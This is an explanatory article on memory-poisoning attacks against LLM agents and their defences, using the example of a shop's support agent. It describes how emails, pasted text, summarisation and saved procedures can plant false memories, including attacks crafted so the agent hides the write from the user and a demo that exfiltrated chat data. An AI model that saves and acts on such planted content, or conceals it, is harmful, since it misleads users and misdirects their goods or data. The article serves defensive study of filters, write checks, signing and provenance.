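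Short-lived credentials do much the same job automatically, because they expire after a set time. AgentCore can issue an access token to an agent that is acting for a user. According to the same AWS list, a program can request this token with either the user's signed login token or only a user identifier. The signed token is preferable when Ana is logged in, because it is evidence of her identity from the login service. With only an identifier, AgentCore relies on the program to name the right person, as Mem0 does with `user_id`.

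Expiry works best when someone has copied a credential and taken it elsewhere. An attacker who still controls the agent can usually get a new token whenever the old one expires, so the shop also has to revoke the agent's permission to request tokens.

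## Harmful writes made by the agent itself

Ana pastes a fake courier's email into her chat, and the shop's agent saves the courier's depot as her pickup point. Every access check passes. The token is Ana's, the owner's name matches it, and the shop allows the agent to save delivery preferences. An access check examines something like this:

```
caller:     support agent, acting for Ana
operation:  add a memory
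owner:      ana
```

None of these fields records why the model made the request, so a policy that allows the write when Ana wants it also allows it when the email prompted it, and the agent is again a confused deputy. Rotating keys or shortening token lifetimes doesn't help, because the attacker never needs the agent's credential.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested agents assuming perfect access control. Nobody could tamper with the memory store or break into the user's account, and the attacker could only send emails and calendar invitations. The agents still saved the harmful content in about 98% of tests.

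### Four ways an agent comes to write

Dash and colleagues divide agent-mediated writes into four channels, according to what starts the write and what determines the stored text:

| Channel | What starts the write | What determines the text | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text telling the agent to save something | The instruction | Ana asks the agent to remember her pickup point |
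| Standing policy | Material that seems to fit a general rule about what to keep | The model's judgement | The agent notes that a courier doesn't deliver on Sundays |
| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | A model's summary | The agent condenses a long chat into a few lines |
| Experience turned into procedure | A task the agent has just completed | The model's view of what worked | The agent saves the steps for filling in a customs form |

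An attacker can use each channel through material the agent reads. In the first, the model may mistake an instruction in a document for one from the user. In the second, the agent saves information under a standing policy, so a false statement only has to look worth keeping. These policies are often vague. The version of OpenClaw in the study, for example, used a general rule to save relevant or important information. AgentCore's extraction prompts are also a standing policy.

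Compaction is more likely to keep information that appears often, because the summarising model tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance. Outside text also fills the context window, so a long document can help trigger the compaction that stores its claims.

In the last channel, if one step of a completed task came from an attacker, the agent may save the whole procedure with that step included. Hermes also revises its procedures after using them and treats any step that ran without an error as sound. Later steps may then depend on the attacker's step, which makes it harder to remove.

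### MPBench

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, to measure how often these writes succeed. Its 3,240 attack cases cover work with files, web pages, email, calendars, Slack messages, scripts and saved procedures. In each case the agent performs an ordinary task on material that contains harmful content. A language model then checks whether that content, or a paraphrase of it, has reached the memory store. If it has, the agent gets a related question in a new session, and the model judges whether the memory influenced the agent's response.

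The team tested OpenClaw and Hermes with their default settings, both running on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "later influence" covers only cases where the write succeeded, and "both" is the product of the two rates. All figures are percentages.

| Harmful material | OpenClaw: written | Later influence | Both | Hermes: written | Later influence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to save | 18.25 | 44.23 | 8.1 | 42.67 | 86.33 | 36.8 |
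| Command that waits for the user's reply | 67.89 | 13.79 | 9.4 | 76.00 | 92.76 | 70.5 |
| Repeated claim | 45.10 | 11.31 | 5.1 | 85.17 | 69.86 | 59.5 |
| False fact | 8.33 | 5.93 | 0.5 | 64.50 | 42.12 | 27.2 |
| False record of a past task | 31.67 | 11.72 | 3.7 | 73.33 | 35.45 | 26.0 |
| Bad step in a new procedure | n/a | n/a | n/a | 58.33 | 61.67 | 36.0 |
| Average | 34.25 | 17.40 | 5.3 | 66.67 | 64.70 | 42.7 |

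On Hermes, about 70.5% of attacks using a command that waits for the user's reply both reached memory and influenced a later session (0.7600 × 0.9276 = 0.705). This multiplication is valid only within one kind of attack. Multiplying OpenClaw's two averages gives 6.0%, which is too high, because the material it saved most often was not the material that influenced it most.

A command of this kind takes effect when the user says something common, such as "yes". On OpenClaw it got into memory almost four times as often as a direct command, probably because the model treats the user's "yes" as consent to the write, although the user was answering a different question. This matters for any design that relies on user approval.

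Both agents ran on the same model, so the large gap between them must come from how they handle memory. Dash and colleagues point to Hermes's looser rule about what to keep and its low compaction threshold of 2,200 characters. Hermes also loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't change one feature at a time, so it can't show how much each contributes.

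The study's main limitation is that it tested only one model, and another might resist more or fewer of the attacks. The test also put email, Slack and web content directly into the prompt, with a label and an instruction to treat it as untrusted outside data. A deployed agent would normally fetch such content with a tool and might get no such warning. Another language model wrote the cases from templates, so the percentages for these cases don't predict how often a real agent will be attacked.

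### One email and no second chance

A real attacker usually can't watch an agent's reaction and try again. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied what such an attacker could do with a single email. Their attack, MemGhost, uses a small language model to write an email meant to plant a false memory in the agent. In training, that model tried its drafts on a stand-in agent, and another model scored whether the stand-in had saved the false memory and whether its reply revealed the attack. In the tests, MemGhost wrote each email without any contact with the target.

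Zhang and colleagues count an attack as fully successful only if it meets three conditions:

full success = (1/N) Σ saved × hidden × used

Each term is 1 or 0. The agent must save the false memory, its reply must not reveal this to the user, and the memory must change its behaviour in a later session. In each of the 56 test cases, the harmful email was in an inbox among ordinary ones.

With GPT-5.4, 87.5% of the attacks on OpenClaw succeeded when it checked the inbox on a schedule, and 75.0% succeeded when the user asked it to check. For an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 71.4% and 48.2%. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Attacks succeed more often during scheduled checks partly because the agent may not send the user any message.

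Zhang and colleagues also switched off the agents' own memory files and connected Mem0 instead. In scheduled checks, the attack succeeded fully in 85.7% of cases on both OpenClaw and Hermes, although MemGhost's training used only a stand-in that kept its memory in files. Moving to a dedicated memory service therefore gave little protection. Running Mem0's software on the operator's servers rather than Mem0's should also make little difference, since the attack works by getting the agent itself to save something.

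These rates probably overstate the danger of an arbitrary false memory. The team began with 200 candidate cases and kept the 108 in which planting the memory directly had changed the behaviour of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4. The 56 test cases come from that group. The experiment also starts with the email already in the inbox, so spam filters could not block it.

Asking the agent to account for itself made a large difference. In a further test the user's request to check the inbox also told the agent to report what it had checked and done:

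| Agent and model | False memory saved: normal request | With report | Full success: normal request | With report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 67.9% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| Hermes, GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 87.5% | 51.8% | 3.6% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 94.6% | 71.4% | 19.6% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | 51.8% | 33.9% | 48.2% | 23.2% |

The attacks fully succeeded far less often, mostly because the reports exposed them. The agents still saved many of the false memories, so the user has to read the report, notice the problem and delete the entry. No one is there to read the report from a scheduled check at 3 a.m., although the operator could send it to a log that someone reviews.

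### The wording that gets through

Torres and colleagues' attack, GhostWriter, also arrives by email or calendar invitation. They tested it on a wider range of memory software, using five systems, including Mem0 and Letta, with four fairly small or inexpensive models. Each agent started with memories of a simulated working week, and the team ran 16 attack scenarios five times each.

Only Mem0 and ExpeL sometimes failed to save the harmful content, because both rewrite text before storing it. Averaged across all systems and models, the saved content took effect about 60% of the time. ExpeL, which stores records of past tasks, had the lowest rates, from 28% to 63%, probably because an agent treats a past task as an example and has less reason to accept it as fact. But an ordinary prompt injection succeeded against ExpeL 92% of the time, so its design isn't safer overall.

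Wang and colleagues found that Mem0's rewriting stops some older attacks. When they adapted AgentPoison to work through conversation, it succeeded 0% to 2% of the time on three Mem0 agents, compared with 43% to 72% on agents that stored text word for word. Mem0's extraction step dropped the trigger phrase, reworded it or separated it from the harmful content. Their own attack combines the trigger and the harmful content in one plausible statement and makes the trigger look like a name, which a model tends to copy exactly. It succeeded 91% to 95% of the time on the same agents.

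Zhang and colleagues similarly found that five simple handwritten attacks never fully succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, although MemGhost usually succeeded against both in scheduled checks. An operator that tests its agent only with well-known attack phrases could easily mistake a vulnerable agent for a safe one.

### A demonstration on Amazon Bedrock

Dash and colleagues mention incidents involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. The Bedrock case is closest to the shop's situation because the cloud provider ran the memory. Unit 42 published it in October 2025 as *When AI Remembers Too Much*.

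The researchers built a travel assistant on Bedrock Agents, an AWS service separate from AgentCore, and turned on its long-term memory. A user gave the assistant a link to a web page the researchers had prepared. At the end of the session, a model summarised the conversation for storage, and the page's text caused it to include the researchers' instructions in the summary. Bedrock added this summary to the prompt in a later session. While helping the user with a booking, the assistant then sent details of the conversation to a server the researchers controlled.

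Unit 42's attack used the compaction channel in a commercial service, Bedrock. The target was an assistant Unit 42 had built, so no customer lost data. The attack needed neither a stolen key nor a flaw in Bedrock's access control, and Bedrock saved the summary to memory through its normal process.

### Filtering what the agent reads

The obvious defence is to scan incoming material for prompt injection before the model sees it. Dash and colleagues tested four such filters on MPBench's attacks and on harmless material. The last two columns below apply their results to 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are poisoned:

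| Filter | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged | Poisoned inputs missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 32 | 999 |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 48 | 44,955 |
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 62 | 330 |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 77 | 53,277 |

PromptArmor, which asks a large language model whether a text contains an injection, gives the best balance. Even so, about 32 poisoned inputs pass, and the filter flags 999 harmless ones. If π is the share of inputs that are poisoned, T the share of attacks caught and F the share of harmless inputs flagged, the chance that a flagged input is really poisoned is

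πT / (πT + (1 − π)F) = 0.001 × 0.6767 / (0.001 × 0.6767 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 6.3%

Only about one in 16 of the filter's alarms is real, because poisoned inputs are rare. If the shop automatically discarded everything the filter flagged, it would lose 999 genuine messages to stop 68 attacks. A poisoned input that the filter misses may still not reach memory, since the agent may decline to save it.

PromptArmor also performed below its average on attacks that looked like ordinary facts or records. It caught 42.50% of these, compared with 84.44% of attacks with recognisable signs, such as commands or repeated claims. When Torres and colleagues ran PromptArmor on a ChatGPT model, it caught 85% of their emails that gave orders but 6% of those that politely described a false fact. The sentence "Our depot has moved to Dock Road", for example, contains no command, and a genuine courier could write it.

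Training on memory attacks didn't solve this. PIGuard improved from 38.33% to 47.67%, but its false alarm rate rose from 0.33% to 5.33%. An adapted version of PromptArmor caught fewer attacks than the original. A filter called DataSentinel missed 91.59% of MemGhost's emails. AgentDoG, which examines everything the agent did during the task, missed 93.46% of them on OpenClaw and 40.38% on the Claude Code SDK agent.

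An easier measure is to warn the model. The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic and EPFL, a Swiss university, showed that harmful text can spread between agents through the files they repeatedly load into their prompts. A one-paragraph warning, which any operator can add, cut the spread to near zero. But MPBench's agents had also been told to treat outside material as untrusted, and many of them saved it anyway. A warning may work against only some kinds of attack, so it can't be the only control.

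### Judging each memory before saving it

Torres and colleagues built AM-Sentry, a check with three levels of strictness that runs when the agent tries to write a memory. Checking at that point makes it possible to examine the proposed memory itself, instead of predicting what the agent will do with incoming text, as an input filter must.

The first level asks a model whether the memory is likely to be useful, which stops very little. The second asks the model for four scores between 0 and 1: usefulness (u), reliability (r), type (t) and origin (o). A higher type score means a riskier kind of memory, and a higher origin score means a more trusted source. Ordinary code then calculates

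U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t(1 − o)

and saves the memory only if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6.

If an email from an untrusted sender, with an origin score of 0.2, contains an instruction to send all parcels to Dock Road, the code rejects it, because instructions have a type score of 1.0 and V = 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8. If the email instead gives Dock Road as Ana's new pickup point, the model may classify this as contact information, which has a type score of 0.1, so V is only 0.08. If the model considers the address essential (u = 1) but unreliable (r = 0), U is 0.6, and the false address goes into memory. V can never exceed 0.1 for contact information, however suspicious the source, even though contact details are among the most dangerous things for a shop to get wrong.

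This fits the results, as the second level still admitted most attacks. With Gemini, for example, 70% to 84% succeeded. The team chose the weights by intuition, and a shop could give addresses a higher type score.

The third level uses a seven-point checklist. It rejects any memory that scores badly on its potential to change the agent's behaviour, and a second model checks for signs that the harmful text has influenced the first. On three of the four models, it let through an average of 15% of attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, it let through 77%, so its effectiveness depends heavily on the model that performs the check.

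The checklist appears to make the agent only slightly less useful. One of the memory systems lost between 0.01 and 0.04 on a score from 0 to 1 that compares the agent's answers with the correct ones. However, the test used the team's own simulated week and attackers who didn't know about the checklist. An attacker who knew about it could write emails designed to pass it. Every write also requires extra model calls, which take time and cost money.

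A larger study also found that defences reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 1,227 cases. Their benchmark, *MemPoison*, has the same name as Wang and colleagues' attack. Without a defence, harmful memories changed the agent's behaviour in 62.55% of cases. Checking memories for consistency when they were written reduced this to 20.09%, and using a language model as a judge reduced it to 17.84%. With either defence, accuracy on harmless tasks fell by less than one percentage point.

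The consistency check worked best when a single record was plainly harmful, leaving a corruption rate of 4.77%. The rate was 22.54% for attacks spread over several records and 27.80% for memories that do nothing until a particular situation arises. In an attack spread over several records, the shop's agent might save three separate notes saying that a courier has opened a second depot, that customers who are out on weekdays should use it, and that the depot is in Dock Road. Each note looks harmless on its own, but together they redirect Ana's parcels. A check that examines one record at a time cannot reliably catch harm that depends on later records or events.

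### Taking away permission to write

A session that can't write to a store can't poison it, whatever the model reads. This holds even if an email is worded in a way that gets past a warning or a model acting as judge. On Claude Managed Agents, the operator decides on write access when attaching a store to a session. The default is `read_write`. If the operator sets `read_only`, the filesystem rejects any attempt to change the store, according to Anthropic.

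The default suits an agent that is meant to learn, but it also gives write access to sessions that don't need it. A bot that answers questions about opening hours, for example, only needs to read the store. Anthropic advises operators to limit write access in such cases because this makes it easier to see which sessions are filling the store, but the security benefit is at least as important.

An agent can't save what it learns in a read-only session. If Ana tells the opening-hours bot about her new pickup point, it can use the information in that conversation but not in later ones. The operator must also choose the session's access in advance, since it can't add or remove a store once the session is running. The shop could give its email-reading sessions read-only access to customers' memories and let the agent save preferences only in chats with logged-in customers. This would stop Ben's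 email from changing Ana's record, but wouldn't protect it from the email Ana pastes into her own chat.

Separate stores let an operator apply different rules within one session. Anthropic pairs a read-only shared store with writable per-user stores, and Zep recommends a separate graph for shared data. If the shop kept its returns policy and Ana's preferences in one writable store, an email in her chat could lead the agent to rewrite the policy for every customer. If the policy were in a separate read-only store, the email could damage only Ana's memories.

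Useful discoveries then spread more slowly. An agent that works out how to fill in a new customs form can save the method for Ana, but other customers benefit only after a person or program copies it to the shared store. Harmful notes can still reach the shared store through that person or program, so copying notes automatically would remove the protection.

### Narrowing what the agent may save

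Many agents do need to write, and for them the operator can restrict the kinds of memory. Dash and colleagues recommend precise rules about what the agent may store as the simplest first defence, and cite OpenClaw's lower write rates as evidence. Code can enforce a stricter rule than a prompt can. For example, the shop's tool for saving delivery preferences could accept only the number of a pickup point:

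```
save_pickup_point(point_id)
```

The program rejects any number that isn't on the shop's own list, so the agent can't save the fake courier's depot. An attacker could still get the agent to choose a genuine but wrong point, which would be a nuisance but wouldn't give them the parcel as easily.

The agent also can't save that Ana is never home on weekdays, because the operation has no field for it. The shop could add one, but it can't foresee everything customers will mention. A reasonable compromise is to use fixed fields for anything that moves goods, money or permissions, and to allow free text for things like tone or favourite colours. The program that places orders should then ignore the free text, or an attacker will put the address there.

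If the shop restricts the agent's write operation but still sends whole chats to a memory service that extracts memories automatically, the service may save the false depot anyway.

### Quarantine and approval

The shop can store useful but risky memories without using them until someone approves them. Zep's metadata can hold a `review_state`, and the application can require the value `approved` before it uses a memory to propose an action. The application's own code has to set this value, because if the model could set it, a harmful email might cause the model to approve the email's contents.

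On Claude Managed Agents, an operator could do something similar with two stores. The agent would have read-only access to a store of approved memories and could write new notes to a second store. A reviewer would then copy the good notes to the approved store through the interface, and later sessions would attach only that store. Anthropic also offers a process called dreaming, which writes a tidied version of a store and leaves the original unchanged. A reviewer can then compare the two before any agent uses the new one.

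Human review takes a lot of time at scale. With PromptArmor's results above, a reviewer would have to read about 1,067 flagged inputs for every 100,000. At a minute each, that is almost 18 hours of work to find 68 attacks, and 32 others would never reach the reviewer. People who reject one item in 16 may also start approving without reading. It makes more sense to choose items for review by what they could do, so that reviewers check every new bank account but not a preference for short emails.

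A reviewer can't tell from a memory's wording whether it is genuine. A provenance label would help by showing that the Dock Road address came from a pasted email, but Ana is the one who knows whether the address is right. The shop can show her the exact change on a page that requires her login and ask her to confirm it there.

The confirmation should come from a button that the shop's program displays. The button should apply to one particular change, and the model should be unable to press it. A "yes" in the chat isn't enough, because the model can't reliably tell which question Ana was answering, and MPBench's most successful attack on Hermes was triggered by exactly that word. Pressing the button takes Ana a few seconds, and her old address stays in use until she responds. That seems reasonable for a parcel, but if the agent asked her to confirm every small preference, she would soon stop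 reading the questions.

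## Proving where a memory came from and whether it was altered

Ana confirms her new pickup point with the shop's button, and the shop saves it in the hosted store. When the agent retrieves the record three months later, the shop needs to know who wrote it and whether anyone has changed it since. These are separate questions, because someone may have altered a record that Ana wrote, and a record nobody has altered may have come from a stranger. NIST's (2020) guidance on cryptography for American government agencies lists source authentication and data integrity authentication as separate services, and recommends cryptography for data in storage as well as in transit. The provider's encryption answers neither question, because the provider decrypts and updates records for anyone whose request it accepts.

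### Hashes, codes and signatures

A hash function computes a fixed-length digest from a text of any length, as Route Fifty's *Guidelines released for secure use of digital signatures, hashing* (2009) explains. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same digest. NIST plans to retire an older function, SHA-1, by the end of 2030, so a new system shouldn't use it.

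A digest stored beside the record gives little protection, because anyone who can edit the text can also replace the digest. A message authentication code fixes this by adding a secret key. Dang, in *The Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, a NIST standard, describes the usual method, which combines a hash function with a key that the sender and the checker share:

HMAC(K, m) = H((K₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

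H is the hash function, m is the message, and K₀ is the key K adjusted to H's block length. The strings opad and ipad are fixed patterns, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and ‖ joins them end to end. The method hashes twice because a single hash of the key followed by the message is unsafe with SHA-256. Someone who saw the code for one message could work out a valid code for certain longer messages without knowing the key.

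In 2025 NIST proposed moving this standard into a newer publication, partly to add details for a later family of hash functions. The method remains in use.

A writer creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. With HMAC, everyone who can check a code can also forge one, so if the support agent and the returns agent share a key, a valid code doesn't show which of them wrote the record. Signatures solve this if each agent has its own private key. HMAC is enough for a shop whose single server both writes and checks the records.

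### A code for Ana's address

Ana's first record named Mill Street. In June she switches to Station Road, and the shop's server computes a code for the new version:

```
message = encode("shop-memory", "mem-0417", "ana", 2,
                 "Ana wants parcels sent to Station Road")
code = HMAC(key, message)
```

The fields are the store, the record number, the owner, the version and the text. The server turns off the provider's extraction so that the store keeps the text word for word, and it saves the version and the code as metadata. The key used to compute the code never leaves the server, so neither the provider nor someone who steals the shop's API key can compute a valid code.

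The `encode` step has to mark where each field ends. If the program only joined the fields, owner "ana" with version 12 and owner "ana1" with version 2 would both produce "ana12", so the same code would match both records. If the provider assigns record numbers only after saving, the shop can generate its own number before saving.

When the record comes back, the server recomputes the code and discards the record if the two don't match. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes this kind of check, in which a program outside the model drops unsigned or wrongly signed memories before the model sees them. The table shows how the shop's code handles five events, first alone and then with some information kept outside the store:

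| Event | Code alone | With outside information |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the text to say Dock Road | Caught | Caught |
| Someone moves Ana's record to Ben | Caught | Caught |
| Someone puts back the Mill Street version | Missed | Caught |
| The store withholds the record | Missed | Caught if the shop knows what to expect |
| The agent saves a false record with the valid key | Missed | Missed |

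The edited text fails because it no longer matches the code. The moved record fails only if the server recomputes the code with the owner from Ben's login session. If the server used the owner named in the record, a copy that still named Ana would pass.

### Replayed and missing records

The Mill Street record was genuine in March, so its code is still valid in June. To catch a replay, the shop keeps a table in its own database with the latest version number of each record. The table gives version 2 for mem-0417, so the server refuses version 1. The server should update this table before it writes to the store. If the write fails, the shop refuses the old address and has to ask Ana again, but it doesn't send a parcel to the wrong place.

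A withheld record leaves the server with no code to check. The version table helps here too, because it lists every record that should exist. A large store can use a Merkle root instead, which is a single digest for a whole collection. The program hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one digest is left. For four records with digests h₁ to h₄:

root = H(H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄))

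If anyone changes, replaces or removes a record, the root of the hash tree changes. The shop must keep its own copy of the root, which is only 32 bytes with SHA-256, because a provider that held both the records and the root could restore old versions of both. To prove that one record belongs to the collection, the provider sends the neighbouring digests on the path up to the root: 10 digests for 1,024 records and 20 for about a million.

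Such a proof doesn't show that a search returned everything it should have. If the shop asks for the ten memories nearest to Ana's question, the provider could leave out her address and return ten others, each with a valid proof. The shop can fetch the address by its record number, or download all of Ana's records and recompute a root for them. Either is easy with a few dozen memories, but downloading millions would be too slow.

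Several servers also have to agree on the latest root. Otherwise a dishonest provider could carry out a forking attack by showing one server the June records and another the March ones. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns of forking and replay even for agents that run in trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor. It describes a defence in which protected programs on different machines synchronise their counters and accept a state only when enough of them agree.

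The shop's code also leaves the embedding unprotected. Someone could keep Ana's text intact but change its embedding so that searches about delivery never return it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) proposes signing the embedding together with a hash of the source, time and author. Its claim that this would eliminate database poisoning is too strong, because an authorised author can still sign a false text. Services such as Mem0 also compute embeddings themselves, so the shop may never see the embeddings it would have to sign. *MutMem* (2026) extends signing to the weights that affect how readily an agent recalls a memory, covering the old and new values at each change.

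None of this helps with the last event in the table. When Ana pastes the fake courier's email into her chat and the agent saves the Dock Road address, the shop's own server computes a correct code for the memory, which shows only that the server wrote it. To learn that the address came from an email, the shop needs a record of what the agent was reading at the time.

### When the service rewrites the text

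The worked example depends on the memory service returning exactly the text that the shop sent, but memory services exist largely to rewrite text. Ana may write "I'm never in on weekdays, so use Mill Street from now on", and the service may store "Ana wants parcels sent to the pickup point in Mill Street". A code computed over her message doesn't match the stored sentence. Even if the service kept both, the code couldn't show that the sentence follows from the message.

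The shop could read each new memory back and compute a code for it. That would catch later changes, but the shop would be vouching for whatever the provider's model had written. It could also run the extraction on its own server, but it would then be doing much of the work it pays the provider to do.

A memory needs a link to its source. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in agents, recommends recording the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote the memory, the supporting evidence, the kind of transformation, the confidence and the history of updates. It also recommends that a store distinguish raw observations from extracted facts, inferences and revisions. For example, "Ana is never home on weekdays" is close to Ana's own words, while "Ana works in an office" would be an inference.

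Lin and colleagues state a condition for this, which they call Provenance Visibility:

PV(M_t): for every m ∈ M_t, Queryable(m) and LineageComplete(m)

Queryable(m) means an authorised auditor can retrieve the provenance record for this version of the memory and follow it. LineageComplete(m) means the record lists the original writes and every earlier version that went into the memory. Suppose a service merges two chats into "Ana uses Mill Street on weekdays and Station Road on Saturdays". If the record lists only the second chat, an auditor can query it, but the lineage is incomplete.

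An operator can test the condition by giving the service conversations with known sources, letting it summarise and merge them, and comparing its provenance records with those sources. Lin and colleagues suggest measuring the share of entries that an auditor can trace to a source. A service that scored 95% would be useful but would still fail the condition, which covers every entry. They also suggest checking what less privileged users can see, because provenance can leak information. The source of a shared note about customs forms might reveal that Ana had ordered something from abroad.

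A poisoned memory can satisfy Provenance Visibility. The condition holds if the record shows that Dock Road came from the courier's email, but the shop still has to decide what an email is allowed to change.

When an operator adds text through Zep's `graph.add` call with metadata such as the source and a ticket number, Zep copies that metadata to the facts, entities and summaries it derives from the text. The shop could then trace the Dock Road fact to an email. But Zep warns that customers can write this metadata, so somebody with a suitable key could relabel the email as a message from Ana. The shop could detect the relabelling by including a message authentication code over the original text and its labels, but the code would not show whether Zep's model had summarised the email correctly.

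### MemLineage: carrying distrust through a summary

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) combines signatures with a record of what each memory came from. Each entry holds its text, its writer, hashes of the source and of the prompt at the time, a trust level, and a list of parent entries with a weight for each. The writer signs all of these fields. A program adds every entry to a Merkle log, and the machine that runs the agent keeps the log's root.

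To delete an entry, the program adds a signed marker to the log and leaves the original in place. This prevents anyone from removing a record unnoticed, but a proof that the deleted entry is in the log still succeeds. The program therefore also has to look for the marker when retrieving an entry. The four retrieval checks that Ouyang and Hou list don't include this step.

Trust levels run from 0 for trusted material to 3 for outside material. The system calculates the level of a new memory c from its parents p:

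trust(c) = max over p of 1[w(p, c) > τ] · trust(p)

The weight w(p, c) estimates how much the parent influenced the new memory. The bracket equals 1 if the weight exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. If τ is 0.3 and the agent writes a summary based on the courier's email (level 3, weight 0.9) and the shop's delivery policy (level 0, weight 0.8), the summary gets level 3. The agent can still tell Ana what the courier says, but a separate program will not redirect her parcel on that basis.

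Ouyang and Hou prove that untrusted memory stays untrusted through any number of rewrites, as long as every link in the chain has a weight above the threshold τ. They prove this one link at a time, by showing that an untrusted parent always makes its child untrusted when the link between them has a weight above τ.

The main test used three scripted attacks. In the first, the harmful entry had no valid signature. In the second, it arrived by a route the agent treated as legitimate and carried the agent's own valid signature. In the third, the agent summarised outside material and signed the result. Signatures alone stopped only the first attack, while the full system stopped all three. No model made decisions in this test, so it shows that the mechanism works as designed but doesn't measure how often it would stop a real attacker.

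Tests with live models were small. GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the harmful action in 25% of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage, although the 95% confidence interval for the rate with MemLineage reaches 16%. MemLineage takes about 0.2 milliseconds to write an entry, while a call to a large model takes hundreds of milliseconds.

The guarantee depends on the weights. The simplest method gives a weight of 1 to everything the agent had retrieved or received from a tool. This rarely misses a source that the program recorded, but a harmless note written after reading the courier's email becomes untrusted too. A second model can judge the influence of each source more finely, but its estimates may fade as the agent rewrites its own notes. Ouyang and Hou consider a judge whose scores start at 0.9 and shrink by 30% at each step:

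| Rewrite | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

With the threshold τ at 0.3, the fifth rewrite loses the warning. By default, a memory with no parent above the threshold counts as trusted, so an attacker benefits from persuading the judge to give low scores. A note also counts as trusted if the agent saves it without recording its parents. Ouyang and Hou report both failures and offer stricter settings. One blocks any sensitive action based on a memory without parents, but it also blocked one of four harmless test tasks, in which the agent acted on an instruction the user had saved directly.

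MemLineage also assumes that nobody has compromised the agent's machine, the private keys or the model. The first two assumptions are ordinary in cryptography. The paper does not specify how several servers would share the root, so an operator with more than one would have to work that out.

### TMA-NM: tying authority to the channel

Louck's system, TMA-NM, labels each memory by the channel it arrived on. Louck calls it laundering when an attacker hides that a claim came from outside. The attacker can do this by having the agent summarise the claim, getting a trusted tool to repeat it, or planting several copies that appear to confirm one another. In TMA-NM, none of these methods gives the claim authority to trigger an action. For instance, a tool's result counts as untrusted if anything the agent passed to the tool was untrusted.

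Before an important action, a program works through these steps:

1. It finds the value that matters, such as the depot.
2. It allows the action if no untrusted memory supplied that value.
3. It also allows the action if at least two independent trusted sources support the value.
4. Failing that, it allows the action once if the user has authorised that exact action.
5. Otherwise it refuses and asks the user to confirm.

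Ana's button could provide the authorisation in step 4. Louck ties the authorisation to the tool, the value, the amount and a single-use number, so nobody can reuse Ana's authorisation for another depot.

Louck checked the rule with TLA+, a language for describing a system precisely enough that a program can examine its possible states. The model had three memory slots and at most two sessions. The checker examined all 3,270 reachable states and found none in which an untrusted memory caused an action without the required support. It did find violations when the decision depended on the text or on a link that the attacker could break.

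A small model can't cover a store with thousands of memories, so Louck also checked an inductive invariant, a property that remains true after every possible step if it was true before. The checker confirmed this for the small model, and Louck argues by hand that the number of memories and sessions makes no difference. The argument looks sound, since no step depends on how many slots there are. But the checker's proof and Louck's argument both depend on correct labels.

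The experiments used eight models. Without a defence, 84% of direct attacks and 68% of laundered ones succeeded. With TMA-NM, none of the 192 attempts at each type of attack succeeded. Louck also ran the system on Mem0's software, where undefended agents carried out the attacker's action in 50% of 96 episodes and protected agents never did. Both kinds of agent completed 95 of 96 legitimate actions.

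The Mem0 test is the most useful for a hosted store. TMA-NM kept the labels in its own record outside Mem0, so Mem0 could rewrite or merge memories without changing their authority. A shop could keep the labels on its own server in the same way, but it would need a reliable way to match each rewritten memory to its sources.

Louck also tested a rule modelled on MemLineage, and 47% of laundered attacks got past it. In that version, the link to the source disappears when the agent summarises, and the system then treats the summary as trusted. Ouyang and Hou warn about this default, but their simplest weighting would keep the link if the program had access to what the agent had read. TMA-NM needs the same information to label a summary correctly. Louck accepts that an agent could assemble a harmful value from several fragments in its prompt without the system detecting it. Neither design works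 well unless ordinary code tracks everything that goes into the model.

*PerMIT* (2026) avoids part of this problem by giving the agent only a reference to untrusted text, not the text itself. When the user confirms a value, the system makes a new confirmed copy and leaves the original marked as untrusted. The history stays accurate because the courier's email doesn't become Ana's statement when she accepts the address in it. The paper's proofs assume that the screen shows her the value accurately, and the proof about actions also assumes that she means the exact value she accepts.

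### A genuine origin and a wrong address

Provenance shows where a claim came from, but not whether it is true. A courier's authenticated system can still list a depot that closed yesterday. Requiring two sources helps only if both support the claim in question. The courier and a business register may both confirm that a depot exists in Dock Road, but neither can confirm that Ana wants her parcels sent there.

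A claim from an untrusted source may still be true. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) in which plain false statements got past a content filter. Ranking memories from untrusted sources lower could restore the accuracy of the agent's answers, but could also exclude genuine evidence. Even under Louck's rule, a false memory can distort what the agent tells Ana.

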